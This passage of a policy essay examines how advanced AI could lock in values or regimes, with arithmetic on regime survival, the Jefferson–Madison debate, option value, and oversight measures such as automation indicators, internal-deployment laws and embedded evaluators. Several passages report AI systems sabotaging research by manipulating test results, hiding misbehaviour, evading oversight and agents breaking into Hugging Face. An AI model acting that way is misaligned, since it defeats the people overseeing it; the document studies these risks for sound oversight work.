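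A settled balance of military power is the hardest to reverse, because the weaker side cannot undo it by voting, suing or paying. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, but it chose to do so, and nobody has disarmed a nuclear-armed state by force. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make defence take so many fewer resources than attack that whoever holds territory at that point keeps it indefinitely. In the past, new weapons eventually overcame defences such as castles and trenches. Lasting defences would protect a small democracy as well as a dictatorship, so their effect on what people can later choose depends on who holds which territory when the balance settles.

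A change can also become harder to reverse while nobody does anything, for example as the clerks who remember the old procedure retire.

### Values that nobody enforces

Values can become hard to change even when no ruler imposes them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI users' values converge on a consensus that suits most groups badly. If developers write the AI's values into a constitution, those values keep pulling users towards the centre, even when users have little influence on each other. Society's norms may then change more slowly. The effect is stronger in networks where a few people have very many connections. The model does not show how strong the pull is among real users.

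MacAskill describes a related, longer-term risk. Moral views have changed partly because children do not simply inherit their parents' values. If most new minds are AI systems whose preferences people choose, each generation may agree with the one that designed it. The problem is still reversible today because a developer can write a different constitution for the next model. But someone has to want that change, and fewer people might want it after decades of converging values.

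### An institution run by AI

In the extreme case, AI systems run an institution that pursues the same aims for as long as it exists. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

MacAskill illustrates the argument with a dominant world power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It puts that AGI in charge of the country, or builds all police and military systems to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in doubtful cases. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places. As other systems learn and change, it reloads the stored AGI to check that they still have their original aims. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and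 Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

This works only if several premises hold. The first is that the institution can store its aims exactly. Judges applying a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought of a new case, whereas a stored AI system could answer questions about the case. Keeping several copies protects the data from errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, a majority will be wrong at that point about once in 3,400 cases. With five copies, this falls to about once in 100,000. The errors have to be independent, so the institution would keep the copies far apart.

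The argument also assumes that the institution has solved alignment, which nobody has done yet. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could stop others from moving faster with less care. If alignment remains unsolved, they expect misaligned AI systems would probably end up in charge, so voters would not necessarily regain the choice.

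Next, the aims have to stay the same as the AI system learns. A system must learn about the world to act in it, and what it learns could shift its aims. Checking against the original therefore matters, especially if each system builds the next. Suppose inspectors can detect only changes larger than one unit. If they compare each generation with the one before, fifty changes of one unit each in the same direction could add up to fifty units without anyone noticing. Comparing every generation with the original would keep the total at about one unit. It would also limit the traits that systems inherit unintentionally.

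An AI system that inspects its successor may not understand it if the successor is much more capable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each system only slightly more capable than its inspectors, assigning several inspectors to each, and using tools that reveal a system's internal reasoning. A very cautious institution could also forbid its systems to consider troubling arguments, or even halt technological progress so that it never has to apply its old aims to new questions.

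All this caution would take a lot of resources, and a rival that did without it could overtake the institution. The final premise is therefore that the institution has enough economic and military power to fend off every rival. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this premise, because the institution can keep using inefficient alignment methods and frozen technology only if rivals can't overtake it with better ones.

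Finnveden and colleagues consider how such a power might watch everyone. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost perhaps $10 an hour. By simple arithmetic, an AI guard running around the clock at that price would cost $87,600 a year. One for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the total would be $7 trillion. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that the power would need to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons or escaping into space.

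A single country could set up a similar institution within its borders, but it would have to keep its share of world power. Two countries could also have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, though each side would need to verify the other's systems.

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident about storage and about a dominant power's ability to defend itself, but less confident about alignment and drift. They argue that such institutions are possible, without claiming that anyone will build them. Their claims cover millions or even trillions of years. Keeping a regime stable for fifty years would be much easier, and enough to take the choice away from everyone who is now an adult.

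### Escape velocity

A regime's hold on power could become irreversible well before it has all the technology it needs to rule indefinitely. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make a further 20 years likely, then use the 20 years to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he adds that this could happen without a grand plan, because a group might at first only protect its own position and start to lock in laws and values later.

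MacAskill gives no probabilities, but some arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Take a regime with a 20 percent risk of losing power in its first period, and let the risk halve in each later period. Its chance of never losing power is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

If the risk stays at 20 percent per period, the chance of surviving even ten periods is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The table adds three cases in between.

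| Risk of losing power, starting at 20% | Survives 10 periods | Survives 100 periods | Never loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 11% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Falls by a tenth each period | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first risk | 54% | 34% | 0% |
| Halves each period but never drops below 1% | 63% | 25% | 0% |
| Halves each period | 65% | 65% | 65% |

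A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its risks of ending in each period add up to a finite total. Even if the risk keeps falling, the total can grow without limit, as it does when the risk is a half in the first period, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. A small risk that the regime can never remove will also eventually end it.

The periods in MacAskill's example double in length, so halving the risk in each period means cutting the yearly risk to roughly a quarter. A 20 percent risk over 10 years is about 2.2 percent a year. A 10 percent risk over the next 20 years is about 0.5 percent a year, and a 5 percent risk over the following 40 is about 0.13 percent a year.

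However, a regime could last a long time without being permanent. If each period is ten years and the regime's risk of ending never falls, it would still have a 33 percent chance of lasting fifty years.

### What would make the risk fall?

Finnveden and colleagues name four things that have brought down governments or changed their values: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. AI could weaken all four. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters far more easily than from human ones. They also expect AI to help people make binding commitments that last indefinitely, so rivals might settle their disputes for good instead of fighting.

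Longer lives might matter less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which finds that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

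Stability could also become easier to maintain. A regime that has already built a system for inspecting its AI might need little further effort to extend its expected life. But an intelligence explosion would at first bring new weapons and ideologies faster than any government has had to handle before. The risk that the regime falls might then rise in the early periods, which matter most in the calculation.

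History offers little evidence that the risk of collapse keeps falling as a state or empire ages. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) examined more than three millennia of empires and found that their risk of collapse stayed constant as they aged. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk for premodern states rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off. Washington State University reports that Chinese dynasties lasted at most about 300 years. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in Africa, found that the risk in many countries fell at first and later rose again.

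Individual rulers seem to become safer the longer they hold power. According to *Empirical Claims Svolik*, a summary of a book by the political scientist Milan Svolik, dictators who have been in office longer are less likely to lose power to their inner circle. This could partly be selection, since weak dictators fall early and strong ones remain. Abramson and Velasco, in *Time is Power*, reduce this problem by using the random timing of European monarchs' natural deaths. The successors of monarchs who had ruled longer were deposed less often. So time in power can make a regime more secure, but this is far from showing that its risk of losing power would keep halving.

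### Which objections reach the premises?

No regime has yet achieved permanence, even when its rulers sought it, which is a reason to doubt that AI could make one permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god but Aten, and traditional worship gradually returned after his death. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. This objection extrapolates from history and does not show which premise of the argument for permanence is false. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot, so past change does not rule out later permanence. Past rulers died and relied on people who could disobey them, but an AI-run institution would have neither weakness.

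His reply works well for a fully automated institution. But a regime in its first decade would probably still need human soldiers, engineers and allies, so history remains a reasonable guide to its early risks.

The economist Robin Hanson raises more specific objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to an earlier book by MacAskill. He doubts that any one power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. He notes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots". A program that never changes stops working properly as everything around it changes.

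This challenges the premise that aims stay the same through learning. Firms are a weaker comparison than software, because no firm can ask an exact copy of its founder for advice. An AI institution could, but it would still have to apply its original aims to a world that had changed. It could avoid that by preventing the world from changing, which again requires power over everyone else.

Hanson doubts that anyone will get such power. The only plausible route he finds in MacAskill's book is a single AI that very quickly becomes far more capable than the rest of humanity, and he considers that unlikely. The gaps between AI developers are short today, which supports his view. MacAskill argues in a later essay that if growth keeps accelerating, even a small lead could soon become decisive. Whether growth will keep accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, and estimates of those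 returns are too uncertain to tell.

Competition among AI systems is a problem for the same premise. Without a dominant power, an institution that resets its systems and inspects every discovery could lose to a less careful one. Finnveden and colleagues think this pressure would be weaker if AI systems were equally good at gaining resources regardless of their final goals, because no set of values would have an advantage. That is plausible for very capable systems, but the inspections would still take time and resources.

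Even if competition prevents any one power from taking over, voters may not regain the ability to choose. Hanson points out that competition could itself cause one set of values to prevail, the set that spreads best. Legislatures could not repeal those values because no government would have imposed them.

Hanson's last objection is to the institutions MacAskill's book favours, which would limit competition between countries and give humanity time to reflect before it commits to anything permanent. Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to do this would bring about a lasting convergence of values much faster than competition would. MacAskill acknowledges part of the difficulty. He says people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". Whether or not binding later people can be justified, the founders of such a body would have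 to decide who could dissolve it and make sure those people kept the power to do so.

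## Should the present keep options open for later voters?

Anyone who sets up an institution to prevent a worse lock-in binds people who never agreed to it, many of them not yet born. Long before AI, political thinkers disagreed about whether anyone has the right to do this. The best-known exchange was between two future US presidents, Thomas Jefferson and James Madison.

### Should laws expire?

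In September 1789 Jefferson was in Paris, where a revolutionary assembly was writing France's first constitution. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another. The earth, he wrote, "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it produces, but not use it up. He reasoned that a landowner's claim ends when he dies, so he has no natural right to make the next occupant pay his debts, and that a generation, as a collection of such people, has no such right either.

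Jefferson then calculated how long a generation's decisions could remain valid. He used a French table of ages at death to work out that, in a country with a steady population, half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be dead by then. He concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

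Jefferson thought later voters' power to repeal laws they dislike would be enough only if a majority could always get its way without obstruction. In practice, he wrote, representation is unequal, factions take over public councils and bribery corrupts them. An end date means that a law's supporters must act to renew it, rather than its opponents having to act to repeal it. Even if the legislature of 2030 repealed every law that supports its AI model, it might still be unable to do without the model.

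Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He argued that if constitutions expired regularly, governments would lose the respect that comes with age, and a country might have no government between one constitution and the next. He also thought that some debts should pass to later generations, as long as those generations did not owe more than they had received. In his view, the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state, and they owe something for the improvements that the dead made to it. Borrowing to repel an invasion, for example, benefits people who are not yet born, and repaying the debt may take more than 19 years.

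His most practical objection is to end dates on ordinary laws. Most property rights depend on these laws, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over the terms of renewal. Renewing a good law would also face the same obstacles as repealing a bad one. For example, if a law against training military AI to obey one person expired in 2045, anyone who wanted such an AI army would only need to block the renewal. End dates are therefore better suited to laws that give someone a power or a licence than to laws that protect people from abuse.

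Madison thought people silently agree to the laws they grow up with if they do not object. He thought this assumption was unavoidable, because even majority rule binds only those who have accepted it, and nobody asks each new adult to accept it. But silence is weak evidence of agreement if people do not know what they could object to. Someone who uses a chatbot without knowing which values its developer trained into it has hardly agreed to those values. Still, Madison welcomed Jefferson's principle as a curb on "imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens" on later people.

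Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) revives Jefferson's idea that laws should expire, proposing that major new laws and institutions end after a period such as 20 years unless legislators reauthorise them. The period could also end once computers had done a certain amount of computation. A computation limit makes sense for AI because Jefferson based his limit of 19 years on how long people live rather than on how fast the world changes. If AI software keeps doubling in quality every 4.5 months, it will double about 50 times in 19 years. Forethought considers temporary rules most useful for questions nobody can yet answer, such as what rights AI systems should have.

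### Can a constraint give people more choice?

The legal theorist Stephen Holmes defends constitutions that are hard to change. His *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over Americans today. His answer, as Kis (2009) summarises it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If the losers of every vote could reopen the question of who votes and how votes are counted, no vote would settle anything. By making the procedure hard to change, the founders give later people an ability to decide together that they would otherwise lack.

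Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices. The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens' song without swimming to his death. He ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged to be released. Many writers think of a constitution in the same way, as a society's protection against its own future panics and temptations.

The political theorist Jon Elster helped popularise this comparison and later criticised it. In *Ulises revisitado*, he takes back his earlier suggestion that regular elections let voters protect themselves from their own impulsiveness, because no electorate has ever done this. A historian friend had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this exaggerated but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-restraint.

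The French constitution of 1791, for example, barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. He had threatened the assembly with troops two years earlier and had no part in writing the rule, so the assembly was binding him rather than itself. Elster also imagines an assembly in which 51 percent favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority soon. They could write those rights into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to remove them. He does accept some real cases of self-binding, such as the Hungarian parliament's creation in 1989 and 1990 of a court that could strike down parliament's own laws.

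Kis describes a further objection from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Ulysses is out of his mind under the sirens' spell, but later voters who disagree with the people who wrote a constitution may simply have different views. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. This is easy when one of them is under a spell, but it is much harder to choose between the voters of 2026 and those of 2040, who will probably know more about AI. The earlier voters might have the better judgement if companies had meanwhile used AI to manipulate the public, but people could claim that any majority they disliked had been manipulated.

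### Procedure or outcome?

Holmes's defence and Elster's doubts suggest testing a decision that binds later people by asking whether it protects the procedures by which they decide or settles the outcome for them. A rule that elections must take place every four years protects a procedure, while a rule that the income tax may never exceed 20 percent settles an outcome.

Many rules set a procedure and also favour certain outcomes. Kis argues that procedures are not neutral, because some are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, and people often choose a procedure for that reason. Elster's two-thirds rule is formally a procedure, but it favours whatever is already in force. It therefore helps to ask whether a later majority that disagreed could realistically get its way, and whether the people who wrote the rule would accept it if they expected to be in the minority.

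A developer that trains a model on fixed values could pass or fail this test. Training the model to obey court rulings, refuse to help cancel an election and accept retraining by whoever the law authorises would mainly protect procedures. If the developer also trained it to tell everyone that assisted dying is wrong, the developer would be taking a side on a question that voters should be able to decide. This would do little harm if people could choose among many chatbots with different views. It would come much closer to settling the question if the same model advised most citizens, helped draft their laws and evaluated its own successors.

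A developer cannot build a model without values. People will ask the model about assisted dying, and even a refusal to answer reflects a choice that someone made or failed to notice. Even obeying the law can be controversial when, as in Seoul, a president and a parliament disagree. Whether later people can replace a model's values therefore matters at least as much as which values it starts with. An opinionated model that a legislature can have retrained in a few months restricts later voters less than a carefully balanced one that nobody can change.

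A ban on AI-led development, in which AI systems design and build their successors without people, can keep options open for later voters. If the ban is an ordinary law, the next parliament can repeal it. AI-led development will still be technically possible, and there will still be researchers who can judge whether to use it. The ban would not keep options open if repeal needed a nine-tenths majority, or if a body that voters could never remove had to enforce it. Allowing AI-led development can also close off options, because if nobody can withdraw the resulting systems, the first parliament to allow it decides for all later ones.

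Waldron thinks a delay is enough to deal with short-lived panics and temptations, and that it leaves majority rule intact. Elster gives the example of Norway, where one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and a later one must adopt it, so voters have an election in between. A similar rule for AI-led development would let voters reject it before it started. However, Norwegian parliaments sit for four years, and at today's pace AI software would double in quality more than ten times in that period. Legislators would probably have to choose a shorter delay or accept that the rule would stop some projects entirely.

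### How much is waiting worth?

Even a decision that passes the test can be premature. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody can undo the development. If people will later learn more about the costs and benefits, developing now prevents them from using what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is a reason to hold back, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. The extra value of a decision that leaves room to act on later knowledge is called its option value.

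Suppose a government can approve AI-led development now or wait. The numbers here are invented units of value. Acting now brings an immediate benefit of 10. After that it brings a further 50 with probability 0.6, or a loss of 80 with probability 0.4:

10 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 80 = 8

If the government waits until it knows which case holds, it gives up the 10 but can avoid the loss. It then goes ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is 22 more than acting now.

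A rival might take the same gamble in the meantime. Let q be the probability of this, and suppose that everyone shares the later gain or loss while the rival keeps the immediate 10. The rival's action is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 80 = −2 to the government. With probability 1 − q the government still gets the 30, so waiting is worth

30(1 − q) − 2q = 30 − 32q

This is more than 8 as long as q is below about 0.69, so in this example a government should wait even if it thinks a rival is slightly more likely than not to go ahead. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

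| Assumption | Acting now | Waiting | Waiting is better if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting shows which case holds | 8 | 30 − 32q | below 0.69 |
| Waiting provides a test that is right 80% of the time | 8 | 17.6 − 19.6q | below 0.49 |
| A rival that goes first keeps the whole gain, but everyone bears the loss | 8 | 30 − 62q | below 0.35 |
| The bad case costs 30 instead of 80 | 28 | 30 − 12q | below 0.17 |
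| Waiting teaches nothing | 8 | −2q | never |

If the government learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same odds later without the immediate benefit of 10. The gamble is then worth −2, so it would do better to decline and get nothing, which is still worse than the 8 it could have had by acting at once. A pause therefore has option value only if people use it to learn something. Some of what they need to know, such as how a new kind of system behaves, may be hard to learn without building one. In that case, a small trial under close supervision may be worth more than waiting.

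Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who disagree about AI development often disagree about all of them. Someone who thinks the bad case is mild will see little reason to wait, while someone who thinks it could end democracy will put its harm far above 80. But the example shows that the argument "someone else will do it anyway" is weaker than it often sounds, because it justifies acting now only if q is high enough, and governments can influence q. Forethought acknowledges that China could speed up if the United States slowed down. It also argues that each country would probably notice if the other sped up, which makes cooperation easier, and that neither government would want the upheaval of an economy that doubles every six months.

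### Objections to keeping options open

Delay harms people who are alive now. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. If delaying AI research postponed the end of the disease by five years, about three million more people would die, and they would not benefit from whatever society learned in the meantime. Madison's condition also applies to sacrifices by the living, because it would be unfair to ask them to give up far more than later people gain. However, the harm depends on how much more the next models could do for medicine than existing ones can. A government could postpone AI-led development and still let scientists use every existing model, which would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

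Inaction can also close options. If a parliament puts off a decision about training its own AI experts, there may be nobody left to teach them a few years later. Forethought wants countries to delay large-scale use of resources in space, because whoever takes them first could gain lasting power over everyone else. But countries would have to agree on rules for that delay before anyone is able to take the resources. Keeping options open is therefore a reason to act early in some cases and to wait in others.

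Having more options is not always better, either. *Ulysses Revisited* (2009) explains that people sometimes restrict their own freedom to protect themselves against passion or a later change in their preferences. They remove an option, make it more expensive or delay access to it. Societies have even better reasons to give up some options, because one person may use an option in ways that harm everyone else. If a president can command an army that cannot refuse illegal orders, voters may lose all their options. A country can protect those options by giving up the option of having such an army.

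The most difficult objection is that later majorities may choose badly. They could take away a minority's rights or vote to abolish elections. Germany's constitution tries to prevent this by barring amendments to its basic principles, though Elster notes that the ban does not cover the article that contains it. Present voters have a good argument for protecting elections and equal rights, because a majority that abolished them would take the choice away from everyone who came later. They have a much weaker argument for protecting their own views on taxes, schools or the moral status of AI.

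The current generation may also be the one that chooses badly. Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living while he held many people in slavery, and the voters of his day were mostly white men with property. If they could have built an institution that enforced their values indefinitely, later Americans might never have abolished slavery. People today probably have moral blind spots too, and they cannot know which of their views later voters would be right to reject. This seems a stronger reason to keep options open than any particular estimate of what AI will do.

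### Who may decide now?

Someone still has to decide which options to keep, and later voters cannot take part, though many of them are already alive. A person who first votes in 2040, at 18, was about four in 2026. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. AI development affects people in nearly every country, so the principle implies that a few companies, or even the voters of one country, should not decide about it alone.

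Critics say the principle covers too much. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but that does not give them a vote on it. Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that the principle is circular, because we can't know whom a decision affects until the voters have made it. He concludes that the principle would have to include everyone who might be affected by any possible decision, which in practice means giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Other theorists would include only the people who are bound by a law. This is easier to apply, but it would exclude a Kenyan from American decisions about a model that her bank and hospital use.

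The principle still helps identify who has been left out, even if it doesn't settle exactly who should vote. Nozick's example depends on the woman's right to decide about her own life, and a company has no comparable right to decide how millions of other people will live. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), Lazar and Pascal argue that safety rules are not enough and that companies need democratic permission to pursue AGI at all. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. They also warn that democratic inputs "are not the same as democratic control", because whoever invites the input decides which questions people may answer.

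The Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure the difference. It describes how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process, such as an assembly of citizens who are chosen by lottery and hear from experts before they decide. The table applies the levels to a company considering whether to let its models design their successors.

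| Level | What the democratic process does | What this could mean for AI-led development |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Executives decide |
| 1 | Informs the decision | An assembly recommends conditions, and executives decide what to do with them |
| 2 | Writes the decision | The assembly's conditions apply unless executives veto them under criteria set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The conditions apply if they are legal and technically feasible |
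| 4 | Starts automatically | An assembly meets whenever a model passes a certain test of research ability |
| 5 | Controls the process itself | A democratic system decides which developments need an assembly and how it works |

Companies have mostly experimented at the lower levels. In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI system. It used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the principles in a model it released. This is an example of level 1, because the public supplied ideas and the company decided which ones to use. The group included only Americans, although people elsewhere also use Anthropic's models.

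Higher levels are not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding decision can do harm if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if someone can manipulate the process. An assembly could also settle an outcome for later people, as a company could. The framework allows for decisions that bind for only two years, which would let a new assembly correct an earlier one. Level 5 fits Holmes's argument best, since people would have a stable way to decide that they could also improve.

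Levels 3 to 5 require the company to give up its ability to ignore the result. A promise from its executives would not be enough, because their successors could break it, or they might break it themselves to keep up with a rival. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask whether an organisation can bind itself legally or technically to what the public decides. If an assembly refused permission for AI-led development, somebody outside the company would need to know whether the work had stopped and have the power to stop it if it hadn't.

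## Which measures would preserve later choice, and what do they cost?

If a legislature banned a company from letting its models design their successors, it would today have to rely mostly on the company to report whether it had complied. Several proposals would therefore give outsiders more information about AI research. Other measures would slow research down or give more people the power to shape it. All of these measures have drawbacks, and governments or companies could abuse some of them.

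### What could outsiders measure?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators for measuring AI R&D automation. Some would measure how much of the research AI systems do, such as the number of human researchers and how they divide their time. For others, which concern oversight, a company would keep a list of the actions its AI systems may take without human approval, and ask staff how AI contributed to major decisions, such as whether to start a training run. It would also count the times AI systems tried to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, and the defects in AI-generated work that got past each level of review.

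For one indicator, the company tells an AI system to sabotage work in a protected copy of its normal research environment, for example by manipulating test results. The company reports what percentage of these attempts its monitoring caught. A high percentage would suggest that the monitoring works, but it would not show whether AI systems attempt sabotage without instructions. Building a realistic copy is also hard, and Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as low to moderate.

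Any one of these figures could be misleading on its own. A company might employ fewer researchers because it has automated their work or because it has run short of money. Combinations are more informative, and Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects. They suggest that companies report some of the figures to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a company that has handed most of its decisions to AI.

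Companies already know their headcount and spending, so reporting those figures would cost little, while studies of past defects would cost much more. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues also want to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Economists could use those figures to improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort, which would give legislators a better idea of how much time they have.

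### What do existing laws cover?

AI companies use their newest systems internally before selling them, often with fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat this internal use. Most product law assumes that the danger begins when a company sells what it has developed. But an AI system that helps build its successor may do its most consequential work before anyone outside the company has seen it.

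California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use most directly. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both require large developers to explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also submit a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter.

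The two laws differ in some details. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. New York also requires large developers to register, so that officials know whom they are regulating. California does not, but unlike New York's RAISE Act, its law protects employees who work on these risks and report concerns.

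Kwon and Casper find several gaps. Developers must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. Each company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A company could assess a system, then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day for a month. If it judged each change too small to disclose, it could end up with a very different system without having disclosed anything.

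A quarterly summary would at least arrive soon after the research it covers. But if research ran at ten times today's pace, the three months between summaries would bring as much progress as 30 months do now.

Kwon and Casper think the European Union's AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own purposes. The exemption for scientific research should not extend to building commercial models, though nobody has tested this boundary. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, but they must give regulators a detailed report only when they put a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a general description of its safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents.

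A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would let federal officials demand a company's code, training data and model weights. That power would be much stronger than either state's, but officials would first have to know there was something to ask for. The bill's ban on deployment without approval would apply only when a system left the company.

One way to close these gaps would be to regulate what a system does, whatever the company calls it. The law would cover a model once the company relied on it for important work or gave it access to sensitive infrastructure. Alternatively, the law could cover a model once it had used a certain amount of compute inside the company. Inspectors could check a compute threshold more easily, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Either rule would need penalties, which work only if someone discovers violations.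 Kwon and Casper therefore consider whistleblower protection essential, though whistleblowers will become rarer if companies need fewer researchers.

These laws also provide information only to certain governments. California may share reports with its legislature and federal agencies. If the legislature of 2030 is in another country, it has no right to see them, even if that country's hospitals rely on the same model.

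### Can evaluators work inside the companies?

Outsiders could learn far more about a company by working inside it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company give a team of independent evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

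Anthropic committed to the plan regardless of what others did, and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September, recommends similar steps. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

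Embedded evaluators could help counter two mechanisms that limit later choice. They would keep some knowledge of the research outside the company, and they could look for traits that a model passes on during training, which nobody can do from quarterly summaries. They could also carry out the comprehension audits discussed earlier.

The public learned from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the company was speeding up, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. An AI company that invites evaluators can also stop inviting them, an option banks do not have with their supervisors. A law could make evaluators' access permanent and let them show a regulator or a parliamentary committee what they cannot publish. Even then, evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share its assumptions, as bank supervisors sometimes have.

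### Promises to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but it did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Senior executives were among the signers (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

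This modest request fits the argument for keeping options open. Having the tools would not commit a later government to slowing down, but a government without them could not slow down even if it wanted to, and they would take years to build.

Amodei went further in September and argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too poor at deceiving people or attacking computers for researchers to learn much about those dangers from them. Current models are capable enough to study, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the objection that a pause has no option value if nobody learns from it, provided that companies spend the time on safety.

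Companies have been reluctant to slow down alone. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). It has since said that a credible pause would require ways to verify that others had stopped too. This is reasonable for a company that expects a less careful rival to take its place. But the public cannot rely on any company's promise to stop, because the company can withdraw it when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

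In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would require companies to assess risks and would provide for tests, audits and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over the whole process of building their successors, and it would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

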